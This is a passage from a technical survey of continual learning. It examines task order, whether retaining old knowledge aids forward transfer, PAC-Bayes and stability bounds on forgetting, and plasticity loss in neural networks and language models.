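A learner can reduce its dependence on order by keeping more than one starting point. Pentina and colleagues let their learner either extend an existing chain of related tasks or begin a new one. The same idea works when the tasks arrive in a fixed order. In the example with A and B, the learner could store the latest weights for each group and start each new hospital from zero or from one of the stored sets, whichever best predicts that hospital's scores. The first hospital in each group would have an error of 0.5 and the second 0.25. The mean is 0.375 for every order, compared with 0.516 for plain training in the best order.

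After the learner trains on one A hospital, its stored weights have an expected squared error of 0.5 on another A hospital and 1.5 on a B hospital, while zero weights have an error of 1. With 500 labelled scans, the learner can reliably tell which starting point is better, but it would sometimes choose badly if it had few scans or if there were many overlapping groups.

Some learners have partial control over the order of their tasks. Li and Hiratani suggest postponing a task that arrives at a bad time. In *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider tasks that arrive in batches, such as all the hospitals that sign up in one month. They use a small model to estimate how well each task would transfer to every other. They then repeatedly pick the task with the lowest total estimated transfer to the remaining tasks,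 on the assumption that hard tasks should come first. This heuristic is designed for high final average accuracy, so a company that cares about the accuracy of each new hospital's first classifier would need a different criterion.

A company with a waiting list of 100 hospitals could also shuffle it, which makes the first 50 a random sample of the 100. Hoeffding's inequality also covers sampling without replacement, so for a classifier fixed in advance, the average risk over the first 50 hospitals lies within 0.19 of the average over all 100, with probability at least 95%. This guarantee requires no assumption about how hospitals came to be on the list, but it doesn't extend to hospitals outside it.

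The learner may be able to change where one task ends and the next begins without changing when data arrive. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) found that dividing the same gradually changing stream into more tasks altered which parts of it a network retained. They argue that neither order nor similarity can be varied cleanly on its own, since both depend on these boundaries. In AABB, for example, the company could wait for both A hospitals and treat their 1,000 scans as one task. The noise-free learner would then find A exactly, whereas training on the two halves in turn leaves an error of 0.25. Replay also changes the sequence by mixing stored examples into later training, so, as Korte and colleagues point out, the learner no longer trains on the stream that arrived.

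## Whether retaining old knowledge helps with new tasks

A bound on forgetting does not by itself bound forward transfer. Replay and many other continual-learning methods aim to prevent forgetting, partly in the hope that the model will use its old knowledge on new tasks. But a classifier that stops learning after training on one hospital's data forgets nothing, and its error rate at the next hospital could be anything. Linking forgetting to forward transfer therefore requires further assumptions about the learner and the tasks.

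### A theorem linking old and new risk

Friedman and Meir look for such a link in the Gibbs learner, a randomised predictor that weights each classifier h by how well it fits the data. The learner starts from a prior P. After the old task, the weight of h is proportional to

P(h) · exp(−λ·R̂_old(h)),

where a larger λ concentrates the weight on classifiers with few training errors. On the new task, the learner multiplies each weight by exp(−λ·R̂_new(h)), without going back to the old data. Write Q_old for the learner after the old task and Q_both for the learner after both.

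The theorem requires independent samples from each task, a bounded loss (here between 0 and 1) and the same λ for both tasks. On average over the samples, it gives

R_old(Q_both) ≤ R_new(Q_old) + λ/(8m_old) + λ/(8m_new) + R_old(P) − R_new(P).

The left-hand side is the risk on the old task after training on the new one. The first term on the right is the old learner's risk on the new task before training on it. If both tasks have the same distribution, the last two terms cancel, so with plenty of data the final risk on the old task can't exceed the old learner's risk on the new one. Friedman and Meir conclude that, for Gibbs learners, a problem with good forward transfer will also have low forgetting. The premise depends on the converse, that low forgetting brings good transfer, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

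The printed inequality also fails for some pairs of different tasks. Suppose P gives equal weight to two classifiers, A and B. A is always right, while B is wrong on 10% of the old task and on all of the new one. With λ = 10 and 1,000 samples per task, Q_old gives B a weight of about 0.27, so its risk on the new task is 0.27. The right-hand side is 0.27 + 0.0025 + 0.05 − 0.5, or about −0.18, so the inequality fails because a risk cannot be negative.

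The error is in a step that replaces one term with R_new(P), which is too large. The derivation supports subtracting only

M = −(1/λ) · ln( average of exp(−λ·R_new(h)) over h drawn from P ),

which lies between the lowest risk on the new task and R_new(P). In the example M is 0.07, and the corrected bound is 0.25. With this correction, the last two terms no longer cancel for identical tasks. The conclusion still holds for identical tasks with unlimited data, because multiplying by the same weights twice favours the low-risk classifiers even more. But when the tasks are identical, remembering the old one and being good at the new one are the same thing.

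### When the same classifiers suit both tasks

Friedman and Meir's other results rely on the "loss covariance", which measures whether the same classifiers do well on both tasks. It is the covariance, over classifiers drawn from P, between exp(−λ·R̂_old(h)) and exp(−λ·R̂_new(h)). If it is at least zero, then on average over the samples

R_new(Q_both) ≤ R_new(P) + λ/(8m_new),

and the same holds for the old task with its own sample size. This is a modest guarantee, since R_new(P) is the risk of a classifier picked from the prior without any data. It does rule out the case in which the old task leaves the learner much worse off than the prior.

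That case can occur when the covariance is negative. Suppose classifier A has a risk of 0.1 on the old task and 0.5 on the new one, while B has 0.6 and 0.2. Before any data, their average risk on the new task is 0.35. A has the lower total risk over both tasks, so with λ = 50 the learner puts nearly all its weight on A, and its risk on the new task is 0.50. With 1,000 samples, the upper bound from the inequality would be only 0.36. A learner starting from scratch with the same λ would choose B and have a risk of 0.20. The proof fails when the covariance is negative because it drops the covariance from a denominator, which is valid only if the covariance is zero or positive.

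A stronger condition gives a bound that vanishes as the sample size grows. If the covariance is at least exp(−c), the risk on each task is at most c/λ + λ/(8m), where m is that task's sample size. For example, suppose the prior puts 1% of its weight on classifiers that are perfect on both tasks and the rest on classifiers that are very poor on both. Then c is about 4.6, and with 1,000 samples the best λ gives a bound of 0.048.

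However, a learner trained from scratch gets the same bound under this condition. The average of exp(−λ·R̂_new(h)) under P controls the risk of a Gibbs learner trained from scratch, and this average is always at least as large as the covariance. The result therefore shows that one learner can do well on both tasks, but not that the old task helped with the new one.

Both kinds of result extend to T tasks, with the covariance taken between one task and all the others combined. For exact Gibbs learners, the bounds don't get worse as T grows and don't depend on task order, because multiplying the weights in a different order gives the same product. For neural networks, Friedman and Meir approximate the weights with Gaussian distributions and penalise each new distribution for moving away from the last. They restrict their claims to methods that store no old examples.

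In tests on sequences of 100 two-class tasks, this penalty lowered the final error on old tasks from 5.4% to 3.2% when the tasks were similar. The reported forgetting implies that the mean error on first encountering a task fell from 16.3% to 14.7%. The paper lists 3.5% and 2.0% for this average, which don't fit its forgetting figures. Both errors also fell when tasks changed gradually and when they switched abruptly halfway through. Retention and new learning therefore improved together, but the experiments had no learner trained from scratch for comparison, so they don't show whether the old tasks were the reason new learning improved.

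### Less forgetting and better features

In 2023, Chen and colleagues made the best-known experimental case that retaining old knowledge helps with new tasks. Earlier studies had found that methods for preventing forgetting did little for forward transfer, or even reduced it. Chen and colleagues attribute these findings to how the studies measured transfer. The studies scored models on each new task after training them under restrictions that protected old tasks.

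They used their few-shot test on frozen features, which avoids this restriction, to compare several training methods on six image benchmarks. They started from random weights on all six, and on five they also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They computed the rank correlation between retention and few-shot accuracy. Of the 33 correlations in their main table, 26 were above 0.5. The highest was 0.92, for CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, and the lowest was 0.16, for a version of CIFAR-100 in which every task contains one class from each of 20 broad categories.

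Such a correlation doesn't show that remembering old tasks caused the better features. The two methods that usually forgot least, joint training and a form of meta-learning, could use all the data from earlier tasks, while plain fine-tuning used only the current task's data. Training on more varied data could improve both retention and features without either causing the other.

One exception to the pattern was a method that trains a new output layer first and then fine-tunes the whole pretrained network at a tenth of the usual learning rate. It transferred better than methods that forgot less of the task sequence. Chen and colleagues point out that it kept more of its ImageNet accuracy, which they also count as retention. The benefit may therefore have come from the pretrained features, which the small learning rate left largely intact, rather than from memory of earlier tasks in the sequence.

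They also suggest that less forgetful networks have more diverse and better separated features. This explains little on the 20-task version of CIFAR-100, even though that benchmark had the strongest correlation between retention and transfer. When networks started from random weights, average forgetting ranged from 3 to 26 percentage points, but the diversity scores all lay between 224 and 226, with differences smaller than the uncertainty.

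### Retaining or resetting

Lanzillota and colleagues give a condition under which retention becomes harmful. They define transfer efficiency as the improvement in average error during a task when a learner retains all earlier data, compared with one that resets its weights at every new task. Both learners make N updates per task.

Suppose that both learners would eventually converge on every task. Let I be the amount by which the retaining learner's converged risk on the current task exceeds the resetting learner's. Let D_retain and D_reset be the total extra error that each accumulates before converging. The advantage of retaining is then

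(D_reset − D_retain)/N − I.

Retained knowledge usually speeds up learning, which makes the first term positive, but as the task gets longer that benefit is spread over more updates while the penalty I stays the same. For example, suppose the extra errors total 200 for the resetting learner and 50 for the retaining one, and I is 0.05. Over a task of 1,000 updates, the retaining learner averages 0.10 fewer errors per update. The two are equal at 3,000 updates, and at 10,000 the retaining learner averages 0.035 more.

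This limit on task length exists only if I is positive on average. The retaining learner uses one set of weights for all its tasks, so those weights may be a compromise between them. For quadratic losses, Lanzillota and colleagues show that I has two parts, one from this compromise and one from the extra noise of mixing the tasks' gradients. Both parts vanish when all tasks share a solution, so the theory then sets no limit on task length.

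They tested the theory on CLEAR, a set of photographs in ten classes whose appearance changes slowly over a decade. The last column below shows the difference in accuracy after the learners had converged on a task, or come as close as the training time allowed.

| Updates per task | Resetting, average accuracy | Retaining, average accuracy | Average gain | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.465 | 0.681 | 0.216 | 0.066 |
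| 6,000 | 0.562 | 0.713 | 0.151 | 0.011 |
| 9,000 | 0.610 | 0.720 | 0.110 | 0.003 |
| 12,000 | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.091 | 0.0006 |

By the end of the longest tasks, retention had no measurable effect on accuracy, so its only advantage was faster learning. The average gain shrank more slowly than the predicted 1/N, which would have left a gain of only 0.054 at 12,000 updates. This is probably because the resetting learner had not fully converged on the shorter tasks.

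Retention performed worse than resetting when the tasks had little in common. On five unrelated image data sets, average accuracy was 0.430 with retention and 0.470 with resetting. On ten robot-manipulation tasks, the average success rate was 0.274 with retention and 0.514 with resetting. In both cases retention was already worse at the shortest duration tested, while on CLEAR it was still better at the longest. None of the three benchmarks therefore shows the theory's most distinctive prediction, that the gain from retention turns into a loss as tasks lengthen.

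The theory also assumes that the learner gets fresh data at every update, so a longer task provides more data. A hospital with only 50 labelled scans doesn't get more labels by training longer, so old knowledge may remain useful however long the training lasts.

### An assumption that plasticity loss violates

Lanzillota and colleagues assume that learners converge on every task, and most of the bounds on new tasks need something similar. The finite-class bound on excess risk has the form 2s, where s limits the gap between risk and empirical risk, but it holds only for the classifier with the lowest training error. If the learner misses that lowest training error by an amount o, the optimisation error, then

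excess risk ≤ 2s + o.

Bounds on excess risk usually omit the optimisation error o, which assumes that the learner can minimise its training objective as well on task T + 1 as on task 1. Plasticity loss is a decline in this ability. With 1,000 scans and 100 classifiers, 2s was 0.129. If long training on other hospitals raises o from 0 to 0.3, the bound on excess risk rises from 0.129 to 0.429, even though the new hospital and its sample are unchanged.

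An empirical PAC-Bayes bound still holds after plasticity loss because it includes the training error the learner achieved, though its value rises. In linear regression with squared loss, gradient descent can reach a minimum of the training loss from any starting weights, so the exact formulas for linear models can't capture plasticity loss.

### Abrupt and gradual changes

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, show the optimisation error directly. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and gave every image a new random label for each task. Random labels follow no rule, so the network could fit them only by memorising them. Its training accuracy was 100% on the first task but no better than guessing after 50 tasks, although the new labels were no harder to memorise than the first ones. The optimisation error o in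 the bound had therefore risen from 0 to about 0.9.

Liu and Mou then made the change gradual by blending the old labels step by step into a uniform distribution over the ten digits, and then blending that into the new labels. A network that switched in one step declined sharply after about 20 tasks, while moving 2% of the way at a time kept training accuracy nearly perfect. Moving halfway at a time helped only partly. The halfway point is the uniform distribution, so erasing the old labels before introducing new ones isn't enough, and the size of the steps also matters.

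The benefit also appeared on unseen data. In a synthetic text task where the cipher kept changing, a small language model's test score fell to 20% after 50 abrupt changes. Gradually shifting the mix of old and new examples largely prevented this decline. When tasks differed only in how they rearranged an image's pixels, the loss was much smaller, about 10 points of test accuracy over 100 tasks.

To explain the results, Liu and Mou prove that gradient descent can follow a minimum of the loss as it moves. They assume that each new loss is a slightly stretched or rotated version of the last, f_new(x) = f_old(Wx), where x are the weights and W is a matrix close to the identity. They also assume that the loss is smooth and curves upwards around the minimum. If every step is small enough, the weights stay in the basin around the old minimum and converge to the new one.

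This theorem doesn't describe the experiment with random labels, because blending labels changes the height of a minimum, while replacing x by Wx only moves it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the lowest attainable value rises from 0 for definite labels to ln 10, or 2.30, for uniform ones. The region in which the theorem guarantees convergence also shrinks at each step. If each step reduces its radius by 2%, 36% of the original radius remains after 50 steps and 0.004% after 500.

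### Plasticity in language models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) uses ordinary text, a less extreme test than random labels, and models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the token embedding table. The models learned English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded it. They scored each copy by its average validation loss during this training, as a percentage change from the score after the first cycle.

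The models with 5 and 12 million parameters got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. The 83-million model improved until the seventh. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% before it too began to decline. For a model with P parameters, the researchers estimate that the decline starts after

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

language blocks of 5 billion tokens each. By this formula, doubling a model's size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. A model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This agrees roughly with an earlier finding by Springer and colleagues that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

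Three of the smaller models also trained on all eight languages mixed together. They had no old task to forget, but they still became slower at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million model fell below its first score after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time. Constant rehearsal of old material therefore didn't prevent the decline. Abrupt switches between languages may speed it up, but they can't be its only cause.

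The experiment compares the model's later scores with its own first score, so it doesn't show negative forward transfer. A model whose scores have declined may still learn Vietnamese faster than a new one would. The changes were also small, and some of the later decline may come from repeated text, since each language had only 100 billion training tokens and repetition was unavoidable after 20 cycles. The researchers checked the networks for possible causes, including larger weights, inactive units and attention heads with extreme patterns, but none consistently tracked the decline.

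### Better retention with less new learning

In reinforcement learning, Seth and colleagues found that retention can improve while learning on new tasks stalls. Their agents move around a grid and combine objects according to hidden recipes. Each agent trained on ten task distributions in turn. The researchers varied each distribution's diversity by including n floor plans and n recipe structures. The largest value, n = 256, gives 65,536 combinations of the most complex tasks.

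With n = 16, the agent's success rate at the end of training on each distribution rose from 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With n = 256, it rose only from 0.77 to 0.81. But the n = 256 agent's success rate on the first distribution rose from 0.77 to 0.93 by the end of the sequence, although the agent never trained on that distribution again. Its forgetting was therefore −0.16, which is excellent by the usual measure.

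Each agent learned the first distribution from random weights, so it gives a rough baseline for learning from scratch. If the ten distributions are equally hard, the gain by the tenth was about 0.25 with n = 16 and 0.04 with n = 256. High diversity thus left little forward transfer but didn't make it negative. But when the distribution changed only once, greater diversity reduced the drop in success, so a study of two tasks would not have shown the problem.

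Plasticity loss doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The same plateau appeared with larger networks, a transformer, replay of old tasks, and a method that reinitialises little-used units to restore plasticity. It also appeared in a separate physics-based environment. Seth and colleagues suggest that later training keeps refining what all the distributions share but neglects what is specific to the new one. The offline theorems on task diversity don't cover this possibility, because they guarantee that a shared representation will suit the new task but assume that the learner then fits the best prediction layer on top of it.

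### What replay and stability bounds cover

Recent bounds on forgetting follow the training process more closely than earlier ones. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average forgetting on tasks 1 to T − 1 for stochastic gradient descent. It splits forgetting into the rise in training error on old tasks and two gaps between risk and training error, one just after each task and one after the whole sequence. It bounds the gaps by analysing how much the final model would change if one training example were different. Taheri and colleagues earlier used similar ideas for a particular kind of two-layer network.

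For convex losses with slope at most L, a constant step size c and N updates per task on m samples, each gap is at most 2cL²N/m. With c = 0.01, L = 1 and 1,000 updates on 1,000 samples, this limit is 0.02. The bound on the rise in training error is lower when the gradients of old and new tasks point in similar directions.

Zheng and colleagues obtain smaller bounds when the step size keeps shrinking across tasks instead of restarting at each one, but this schedule also limits what the learner can learn from later tasks. With 1,000 updates per task, the step sizes add up to about 7.5c on the first task and 0.01c on the hundredth, so the weights can move only about 1/750 as far on the hundredth task. The bound on forgetting improves largely because the learner has almost stopped learning, like the classifier that stopped after January.

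*Drift and Dependence* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between risk and training error, summed over tasks 1 to T, for replay with a few stored examples per old task. One part of the bound reflects how poorly a few examples represent an old task, and another reflects how strongly the model depends on examples it has reused many times. The tasks may differ in any way, which makes the result general for tasks already seen but rules out a guarantee for task T + 1, since that task could reverse every label without violating the paper's assumptions.

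Replay can still help with a new task if the learner chooses the old data for that purpose. Meng and colleagues gained 0.066 in accuracy on the arithmetic task with ten labelled examples by replaying well-chosen old data. Replaying all old tasks equally gave less than half that gain, and starting from weights trained on an old task gave no clear gain. The benefit of replay shrank as the number of new labels grew, and on some other tasks replay hurt performance once there was little left to improve.

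Choosing old data to help with a new task can also conflict with choosing it to prevent forgetting. Meng and colleagues favour the old tasks most compatible with the new one. They note that InsCL, an earlier replay method designed to prevent forgetting, replays more data from dissimilar tasks because those need the most protection.
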